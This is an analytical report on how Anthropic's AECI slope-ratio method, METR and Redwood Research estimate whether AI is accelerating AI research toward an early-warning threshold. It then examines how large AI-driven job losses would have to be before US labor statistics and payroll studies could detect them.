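Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same item response theory as the original, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal, so its scores are not comparable with public ones. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the ability of about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data.
2. Take each Anthropic model's best score across its settings, and keep only the models that set a new Anthropic record (frontier models).
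3. Choose a breakpoint, and fit one line to the frontier before it and another to the frontier after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.
5. Repeat this with breakpoints at each of the three models before the latest one.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The size of the bend also changed significantly when Anthropic varied the data and the method.

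A further check, called a walk-forward analysis, re-estimated every score at each past release date using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The test is good because it imitates real monitoring, but Anthropic published no figures from it, and there were too few models for it to settle much. By Anthropic's count, eight frontier models came before Mythos Preview. Fitting a line takes at least two points, so only six earlier models can be checked for departures from the trend. With Mythos Preview included, the latest of the seven departures would be the largest about 14% of the time by chance. End-of-sample tests have the same limitation on short series.

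### Why the range is so wide

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope of the later line depends almost entirely on the difference between the two models' scores. An error of 3 points in that difference changes the slope by 3 × 365/61, or about 18 points a year, which is more than the slope of the earlier line.

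A breakpoint at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, gives the later line three models and more than twice as much time. The same error then changes the slope by about 8 points a year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio | Ratio with an error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 a year | 28.8 a year | 1.86 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 a year | 67.4 a year | 4.3 | 3.1 to 5.4 |

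An error of 3 points is quite possible. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gave the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Some errors should cancel out when comparing two models scored on the same benchmarks. But Anthropic calculates its intervals by repeatedly re-estimating the scores from a random 80% of the benchmarks, which probably makes the intervals too narrow, as with the break dates for METR's series.

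Anthropic's own figures soon changed by about this much. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a rise of 11 points in 61 days. But the Opus 4.7 system card, published nine days after Mythos Preview's, put Mythos Preview only 5.8 points above an older trend of 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 was on that trend, the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 8 points, and the slope ratio was about 3.6.

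Keeping only record-setting models adds a bias. A model is more likely to set a record if luck raised its score, so the newest frontier score tends to be an overestimate. This bias most affects a line drawn through only two points.

### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

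Anthropic's most direct argument was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. This could well be right, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, apart from some it gave to external reviewers. People may also underestimate the help they get from AI with routine work around a discovery, such as fixing code or running experiments.

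Anthropic also argued that the slope reflects past acceleration, while the threshold concerns future acceleration. If AI did help build Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models, so by this argument the slope is no evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. Anthropic is right about the delay, but that isn't reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. The delay also means that any warning from the slope is likely to come late.

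The third reason concerned a survey in which technical staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic argued that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed.

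Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agrees that the two numbers differ but thinks they are much closer. It interprets a fourfold gain as employees doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If L is this speed-up and the computing power for experiments stays the same, its formula for the pace of AI progress is

pace = ⅔ · L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent of 0.55 reflects how much research depends on labor as opposed to computing power. Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress and benefit from the speed-up. The other third comes from larger training runs, which don't. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the result depends heavily on which is right:

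| Exponent | Pace if L = 4 | L needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 40-fold figure would require an exponent of about 0.25, just outside this range. The formula may be unreliable for speed-ups above 30-fold, so this doesn't prove the figure wrong. However, Anthropic has published no calculation to support it.

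Redwood Research doubts that the real gain was near fourfold. Its best guess was a 1.55-fold gain, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. People can finish their current tasks four times as fast without being four times as useful, for example if they spend the time saved on less valuable work. METR also suspected that the survey answers were too high. The survey is therefore poor evidence of a fourfold speed-up. However, Anthropic's argument that even a real fourfold speed-up would be far from the threshold is also weak.

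Finally, Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because checking only the positive claims can reveal exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

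For these reasons, AI probably did not cause most of the bend in April. But Anthropic based its decision mainly on daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. This is good evidence on the threshold's first condition but weaker evidence on the second, since a model could speed up research a lot without replacing anyone.

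### A jump or a faster trend?

If Mythos Preview marked a change of slope, later models should have moved further and further above the old trend line, whereas after a level shift they should have stayed about the same distance above it. The two were hard to tell apart in April.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old line, but neither set a record, so they left the slope ratio unchanged. Mythos 5 set a record in June. The summary and conclusion of Anthropic's June card describe Mythos 5 as on trend, but the detailed section places it about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview. These descriptions can both be right, because "trend" can mean the line or its slope. The Mythos Preview jump had shifted the line upward without changing its slope, and Mythos 5 was on the shifted line.

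Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the evidence inconclusive. Although Opus 5 had the highest score so far, Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Excluding it is reasonable but departs from the original rule of keeping every model that sets a record.

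In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that moved the whole line upward. By then it had also revised the earlier scores:

| Model | Score in its own card | 95% interval | Score in the September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5.1 was 1.3 points better than Opus 5 on the same set of estimates, but it appeared slightly worse when the headline figures from separate cards were compared. AECI scores need the same care as employment figures that are later revised.

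Scores from the same card give a rate of progress of about 14 points a year between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and 11 points a year between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, compared with the old rate of 13.6. These rates fit a level shift well, but the evidence is thin. If the pace had doubled after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 would have scored only about 5.5 points above the shifted line, but its 95% interval extends 7 points above its estimate.

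A slope ratio can also keep reporting a speed-up long after a one-time jump. Suppose that scores always rise by 13.6 points a year, except for a single jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview. If the breakpoint stays at Opus 4.6 and the later line has to start from the old one, the ratio is:

| Latest model included | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.0 |

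Five months after the jump, the method would still show a doubling that never happened.

### Measuring research speed directly

Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its research, using internal measures that it mostly keeps secret. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. With estimates this close to the threshold, "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

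METR learned this during an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, in which it interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's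 models gave 1.4.

METR's reading of the AECI is very different from the one Anthropic published in September. Part of the gap could come from the Mythos Preview jump. In a year with 13.6 points of normal progress and one jump of 5.8, scores rise 1.4 times as fast as usual. A straight line fitted through that year, with the jump in the middle, would rise about 1.6 times as fast as usual, which is below METR's estimate but inside its interval. METR also had data on unreleased models, which could show a more recent speed-up that the released ones don't.

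The highest score on the public ECI rose no faster in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. If AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's work, the effect had not yet reached the overall frontier on that index. Anthropic could instead have been catching up with its competitors, or its earlier scores could have been too low, as METR suggests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's view is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since human advances could have caused the bend in April and AI could have become the main cause by October.

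METR's central estimates are too close to the threshold to show whether it has been crossed. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If the pace instead rose to 1.3 times its old level, METR's lower figure, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. With METR's upper figure of 3, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times. In Redwood Research's formula, a factor of 1.8 requires a roughly fourfold labor speed-up, which the formula's author had considered very unlikely in the spring. The author wrote that believing in such a speed-up would cut the expected wait for AI that fully automates coding from about four years to 1.3 years.

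METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A threshold is hard to use as an alarm if people must agree on what caused progress to speed up as well as how fast it is, because they could still be arguing about the cause after the speed-up has ended.

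Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's assessment and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate. METR (2026) had tested a version of Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, which bears on the first condition. Mowshowitz's objection concerns the second.

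Another possible measure is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help, but doubling that share would not necessarily double the pace of research. Suppose the share rose from 25% to 50%, the tasks were equally long and made up all of a researcher's work, and checking the results took no time. The researcher would go from working 1.3 times as fast as without AI to twice as fast, a gain of only 50%. The real gain would be smaller, since checking takes time and staff would presumably give agents the tasks that agents do well. The tasks that agents do badly could also delay the rest.

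Estimates of how much AI speeds up research already affect forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast therefore depends on getting both the size and the cause of that speed-up right.

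## How large must AI job losses be before labor data show them?

A job is a much clearer unit than a point on the ECI, but the surveys that count jobs also have errors. AI would probably have to put around half a million people out of work in the most exposed quarter of US jobs before researchers could reliably detect the loss in unemployment figures. If firms hired fewer people instead of laying people off, the loss could be larger without appearing as unemployment.

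### Five sources of data

| Source | Delay | Coverage | Occupations | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | 3 weeks | About 60,000 households | Yes | Usually small, with a possible jump each January |
| Payroll survey | 3 weeks | About 26% of payroll jobs | No | Two monthly, then one yearly |
| Unemployment insurance records | About 5 months | Nearly all employees | Rarely | Usually small |
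| Private payroll data | Days to weeks | Millions of workers | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Job postings | Days | Millions of postings | Yes | Depends on the company |

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. The household survey asks people whether they worked or looked for work, and it produces the unemployment rate. The payroll survey asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they pay. The payroll survey measures total employment far more precisely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant if it is at least about 122,000 in the payroll survey or about 650,000 in the household survey.

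The payroll survey counts jobs by industry, so it counts an accountant at a hospital as a health care worker. If AI replaced accountants everywhere, the losses would be spread thinly across every industry. Even a clear decline in one industry is hard to interpret. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an economist who points out that insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row. That decline is too long to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether insurers lost claims clerks or sales agents.

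Employers' unemployment insurance filings cover nearly the whole workforce, as Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*. They would be the best source for detecting AI job losses if they came out sooner and more states recorded workers' occupations.

Private data are faster and more detailed than government data. Payroll companies such as ADP have the job titles and ages of millions of workers, which is why the study of young workers in the next section uses ADP's records. But a payroll company's clients aren't a random sample of employers, and a firm that changes provider can look as if it closed. Job postings may give the earliest warning, since firms usually stop advertising before their headcount falls. However, postings don't measure employment directly, and firms may advertise less for one role while hiring more people for a related one.

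### How big a gap would a survey detect?

Suppose a researcher compares 2,000 people in exposed occupations with 2,000 in unexposed ones, and unemployment is 5% in both groups. The standard error of each group's rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.49 percentage points

The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.7 points. A test at the 5% level requires a measured gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 1.35 points. But if the true gap were 1.35 points, the measured gap would reach that threshold only half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.9 points. Unemployment in the exposed group would have to rise from 5% to 6.9%, which means almost 40% more people out of work.

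This calculation assumes that the survey picks people independently. In practice, surveys sample several people from the same household or neighborhood, whose employment outcomes tend to be similar. If this raised the variance by 50%, the detectable gap would rise to 2.4 points.

The detectable gap shrinks only with the square root of group size. With 12,000 people in each group, roughly a quarter of the workers in the household survey, it falls to 0.8 points. With 300, which is more realistic for young workers in a few occupations, it is about 5 points, so their unemployment rate would have to double for the gap to be detectable.

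Researchers can also pool several months of data. This helps less than it would if each month had a new sample, because the Census Bureau interviews each household for four months in a row, skips it for eight, then interviews it for four more. About three-quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and many people who were unemployed in one month still are in the next. The table again uses groups of 2,000. The third column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.4 between each month's sampling error and the previous month's. The last column uses the same assumption and shows how long it takes to reach 80% power if the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.1 points a month.

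| Months pooled | Detectable gap, new sample each month | Detectable gap, overlapping samples | Time to detect a growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | 19 months |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15 months |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 14 months |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 14 months |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16 months |

Pooling two years of data can reveal a much smaller gap, but the average then includes many months when the gap was tiny or absent. For a growing gap, pooling six to twelve months of data works about best, and detection still takes more than a year. A sudden gap of 1 point that stayed constant would take about eight months to detect. Both detection times are for a single planned test, and detection would take longer with monthly checks.

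### Exposed and unexposed workers

*Labor market impacts of AI*, by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), is the most direct attempt to find such a gap. They wanted to settle how to measure AI's effect on jobs before any large effect arrived, so that nobody could later choose a method to suit the result.

They first needed to know which jobs AI affects. Earlier measures mostly rated what a language model could do in theory, but many of those uses have not caught on. For example, a model could speed up authorizing drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Anthropic's model Claude for it. Their own measure, observed exposure, combines theory with real use:

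1. Take the list of tasks in each of about 800 occupations from O*NET, a US government database.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software.
3. Count a task as covered if Claude's users do it often enough for work.
4. Give it full weight if they automate it completely and half weight if Claude only assists a person.
5. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

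If a worker spends 50% of the day on a task that people fully automate, 30% on one that Claude assists with, and 20% on one that Claude isn't used for, the job's exposure is 50 + 15 + 0 = 65%. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had no exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%.

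Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts modestly support the measure. For every 10 points of observed exposure, the bureau forecasts 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034, while the theoretical ratings alone show no such relationship. But the measure reflects only Claude's users, who write a lot of code, so it could understate exposure in jobs where people prefer another company's model.

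Massenkoff and McCrory then used the household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. Their difference-in-differences design measured how much the gap between the groups had changed since ChatGPT's release. A change that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out.

They found no clear rise in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the other group's. The estimated increase was small and indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a relative increase of about 1 percentage point. If that means an increase that would just reach significance, the chance of detecting it is only about 50%, and an 80% chance would require an increase of about 1.4 points.

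The US labor force is about 171 million people, so a 1-point rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers is about 430,000 people, and a 1.4-point rise is about 600,000. A loss of 430,000 jobs would raise the national unemployment rate by only a quarter of a point. The rate fell by slightly more than that in the six months to November 2026, and no one thought it remarkable. Spread over a year, the same loss would reduce payroll growth by 36,000 jobs a month, far below the 122,000 needed for a one-month change to be statistically significant. The comparison between groups is therefore much more sensitive than the national totals but can still miss several hundred thousand lost jobs.

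With 12,000 people in each group and three years of data, the method in the previous table can detect a gap of about 0.2 points, so sampling error alone can't explain a limit as high as 1 point. The rest of the uncertainty probably comes from changes in the gap that are unrelated to AI, which a bigger survey wouldn't remove.

Before ChatGPT's release, workers exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than unexposed workers, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers because more of their jobs had to be done in person. A recession that mainly hit construction and restaurants could hide an AI effect. If it raised unemployment among unexposed workers by one percentage point while AI raised it by the same amount among exposed workers, the gap between the two groups would not change.

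Averaging over a long period can also obscure a recent rise in unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory expect their method to show a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, which they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". It should do so once the higher rate has lasted, but if the rate had doubled only in the last six months of a three-year period, the average over the whole period would have risen by half a percentage point. A sudden recent rise would be easier to see in their monthly chart than in their main estimate.

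The finding is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations up to early 2026, but weak evidence against smaller or very recent losses.

### Losses without unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory did find a possible effect among workers aged 22 to 25. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, so they followed survey respondents from month to month and counted how many started a new job. The share of young people starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The share starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024.

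The fall averaged 14% relative to 2022 over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. It was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such decline. The average includes the time before the lines separated, so the recent fall may be larger.

Small samples are one reason for caution. If the survey could follow 3,000 people of this age from month to month, a 2% rate would mean 60 new jobs a month, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 8, or 13%, which is about as large as the whole effect. People also misreport job changes, and some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. TechInformed reported that the chart was corrected three days after publication because the labels for the two groups had been swapped.

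If AI slows hiring, the slowdown may never appear as unemployment. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must be available for work and usually must have looked for it in the past four weeks. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it can't assign one to the many new graduates who have never had a job.

Suppose firms that usually hire 100 graduates a year as junior programmers hire only 80. Of the other 20, eight take jobs in shops and offices, six go to graduate school, two give up looking and four keep looking. Only the four who keep looking count as unemployed, and if they have never worked, the survey doesn't count them as unemployed programmers. The unemployment rate for programmers therefore stays the same, even though a fifth of the entry-level jobs are gone.

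Total employment can also shrink without layoffs. If 15% of the people in an occupation of 1,000 leave each year, firms have to hire 150 to replace them. If firms cut hiring by 14%, to 129 a year, employment falls by 2% in the first year and 5% after three years. Unemployment is a poor measure of this kind of loss, but employment counts and hiring rates by occupation and age can reveal it.

### How much one jobs report can show

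Even the more precise of the two official surveys is noisy. For example, the November 2026 report showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, which was 96,000 below economists' forecast. That gap is smaller than 122,000, the smallest monthly change the bureau calls significant.

The figure will also change, because the bureau revises each month's estimate twice as late responses arrive and recalculates the seasonal adjustment. It first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September, raised this to 60,000 in November and cut it to 3,000 in December. In December it also cut October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000. The two December cuts, which appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026), total 78,000. Such totals are safer to take from the bureau than from commentary. Econbrowser gave 135,000, which would be right only if September's cut of 57,000 were counted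 twice.

In 2025, the first and third estimates differed by an average of 53,000 jobs, counting upward and downward revisions alike. If revisions follow a bell curve and go up as often as down, there is about a 46% chance that the third estimate for November will show a gain, but only about a 7% chance that it will reach the 90,000 that economists expected. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that hiring was weaker than forecast, but almost no evidence that employment fell.

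Averages over longer periods are steadier, but they can also jump. Payroll growth averaged 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026), the average for the year to October was about 74,000. Most of the difference arose because the later average excludes October 2025, when tens of thousands of federal employees who had accepted buyouts left the payroll. Their departure had nothing to do with AI, but it lowered the twelve-month average for a year.

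Once a year, the bureau also adjusts the payroll survey to match unemployment insurance records. These revisions have sometimes been far larger than the monthly ones:

| Year to March | Revision to employment |
|---|---|
| 2006 | +752,000 |
| 2009 | −902,000 |
| 2024 | −598,000 |
| 2025 | −898,000 |
| 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 |

The 2025 revision removed about 75,000 jobs a month, twice the monthly average if 430,000 exposed workers lost their jobs in a year. Baker notes that the largest revisions usually come at turning points, as in 2006 and 2009. This is because the survey can't immediately include new businesses, so the bureau uses past patterns to estimate how many jobs new firms add and closing firms cut. Those patterns are least reliable when the economy changes direction, which is when accurate data are most needed to detect a break.

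The economy was still growing in 2024 and 2025, so turning points don't explain the large revisions of those years. Baker suggests that employers included unauthorized immigrants in their survey answers but left them out of their unemployment insurance filings. If so, the original figures were closer to the truth than the revised ones, and even a near-complete count based on those filings can contain a false break. The evidence is limited, but hotels and restaurants, which employ many immigrants, had a larger downward revision than the economy as a whole.

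### When zero job growth is normal

The unemployment rate fell in November even though payrolls shrank. In *A weakening labor market*, Gould says it fell "for the 'wrong' reasons", because people left the labor force. Berger thinks the job market is slowly improving. One month of household survey data is too noisy to show who is right, but weak job growth and low unemployment now go together for a more basic reason.

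To keep unemployment stable, employment has to grow only as fast as the labor force. The number of new jobs needed, often called the breakeven rate, is roughly

new jobs needed = growth in the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

If the labor force grows by 100,000 people a month and unemployment is 4%, the economy needs 96,000 new jobs a month to keep the rate steady, and none if the labor force stops growing. Retirements by an aging population and lower immigration have both slowed US labor force growth. In the experimental series without the January jumps, growth fell from more than a million in the year to November 2025 to 337,000 in the year after. By this formula, the breakeven rate fell from at least 80,000 jobs a month to about 27,000. The formula ignores the differences between the two surveys, but Goldman Sachs also estimated in December that job growth of 35,000 to 47,000 a month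 was close to breakeven.

A reported monthly job loss is therefore much weaker evidence of a real one than it used to be. The 122,000 threshold implies a standard error of about 74,000 jobs, since the bureau generally uses a 90% confidence level. Sampling error alone would produce a reported loss about one month in 46 if true growth were 150,000 jobs a month, and one month in four if it were 50,000.

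A lower breakeven rate also makes break tests harder to interpret. A CUSUM trained on years when the economy added 150,000 jobs a month would eventually signal, correctly, that job growth had slowed, but the main cause could be that fewer people were joining the labor force. The same caution applies to the long record of jobs growing alongside automation, because much of the rise in US employment since 1950 came from population growth. If the working-age population stops growing, employment could level off even if automation is no more of a threat to workers than before.

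Forecasters disagree about baseline job growth. For 2027, Carbonaro reports forecasts ranging from an average of 31,000 jobs a month at the Congressional Budget Office to at least 137,000 at J.P. Morgan. Over the year, the gap is more than 1.2 million jobs, about three times the loss of 430,000 exposed workers. Someone who expected 137,000 jobs a month and saw 31,000 might blame AI for slow growth that the Congressional Budget Office had predicted for other reasons.

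The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job avoids most of this problem, because it doesn't depend on population growth and is only slightly affected by aging. In November it was 80.7%, unchanged from October. It would distinguish a shortage of jobs from a shortage of workers much better than total payrolls do, though it can't show whether AI caused a fall.

### Missing answers and a missing month

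The household survey's response rate fell from nearly 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025. A fall from 90% to 70% makes standard errors about 13% larger, but bias could cause larger errors. Suppose 4% of the people who answer are unemployed, compared with 6% of those who don't. The survey would understate unemployment by 0.2 points at a 90% response rate and by 0.6 points at 70%, so the decline in responses would hide a 0.4-point rise in unemployment. Statisticians give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men, but this doesn't remove the bias if the young men who answer are less likely to be unemployed than those who don't.

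A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025. The bureau could still recover that month's payroll figures because the payroll survey relies on firms' own reports, as National Mortgage News' *US payrolls rise 64,000 after October drop, unemployment up* explains. But it couldn't conduct the household survey afterward, so the US will never have an unemployment rate for that month, which Hiring Lab (2025) notes is a first for the bureau. November's estimates were also slightly less precise than usual because fewer people responded, according to Missoula Current (2025).

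Losing the October survey does little harm to the national unemployment rate, since an analyst can estimate October's rate from September's and November's. It does more harm to measures that follow the same people from month to month. Counting the young people who started new jobs in October requires their answers from September and October, and the November count requires their answers from October and November. The missing survey therefore removed two months of hiring data, three years after ChatGPT's release, when researchers were trying to find out whether the fall in young people's hiring was real.

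## Has employment in AI-exposed work left its earlier path?

Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs has probably left its earlier path. The clearest evidence comes from payroll records, which show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of other people their age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has kept growing. How much of the gap AI caused is much less certain, because controlling for education cuts the gap roughly in half and exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT came out.

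### Payroll records for millions of workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the US. It includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the count. This leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

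The study sorted occupations into five groups (quintiles) by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. The least exposed group includes cleaners, plumbers and construction laborers, the middle group includes registered nurses and truck drivers, and the most exposed group includes software developers.

The sample is large but not representative. It over-represents manufacturers, wholesalers, large firms and people in exposed occupations, and under-represents shops and restaurants. Firms that survive also tend to grow. Employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls.

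Job titles are also missing for about 30% of workers. Where possible, the researchers filled the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. Filling the gaps affects the results more than the researchers suggest. Among young workers in the most exposed quintile, employment fell by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, slightly less than in the sample as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. That seems right, but the sample grew twice as fast as US payrolls, so employment in these occupations may hardly have grown nationally.

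### How a fall of 11% becomes a gap of 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed quintiles is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The number of young workers in the sample fell much less than that. At the start, about 57% of them were in the two exposed quintiles:

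| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| Other occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The gap counts anyone who moves between the two groups twice, as a loss to one and a gain to the other. If six of the 57 had taken jobs in other occupations, the gap would be 21% even though nobody would be out of work. Most of the 19% therefore reflects a change in where young people work. Young people have still done worse than other age groups, all of which grew, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

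On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures came from regressions that adjust for changes affecting whole firms, so comparing 13% with 19% would exaggerate the widening. The gap grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and by about 0.4 after that. Allowing for rounding, it has widened at a steady rate.

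### Fewer hires, especially where AI replaces tasks

The gap comes from hiring rates, which have fallen further since 2022 in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. This agrees with the decline in young people's job starts that Massenkoff and McCrory found in the household survey. Over the same period, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop is at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

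A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this pattern. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more workers start them at 22 or later, while many warehouse workers of that age have already been hired. If all firms stopped hiring, the number of 22- to 25-year-old programmers would fall faster than the number of warehouse workers of the same age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the data for the younger group are noisier.

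They also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separate automation (handing a task over) from complementary use (working through a task with the AI, learning from it or checking work). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10% less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was about 4% for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear association with young people's employment, but it was associated with about 2% more growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

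This split is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce it. But tasks that are easy to hand to an AI may also be easy to send abroad or automate with ordinary software, so the split could have other causes.

Base pay has hardly diverged. This could mean that firms are slow to adjust pay, or that they are adjusting bonuses and shares instead, which the data don't include.

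### Interest rates, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles while controlling for other differences between occupations. These are the results for ages 22 to 25, using firms with records back to 2018:

| Control | Difference in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
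| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

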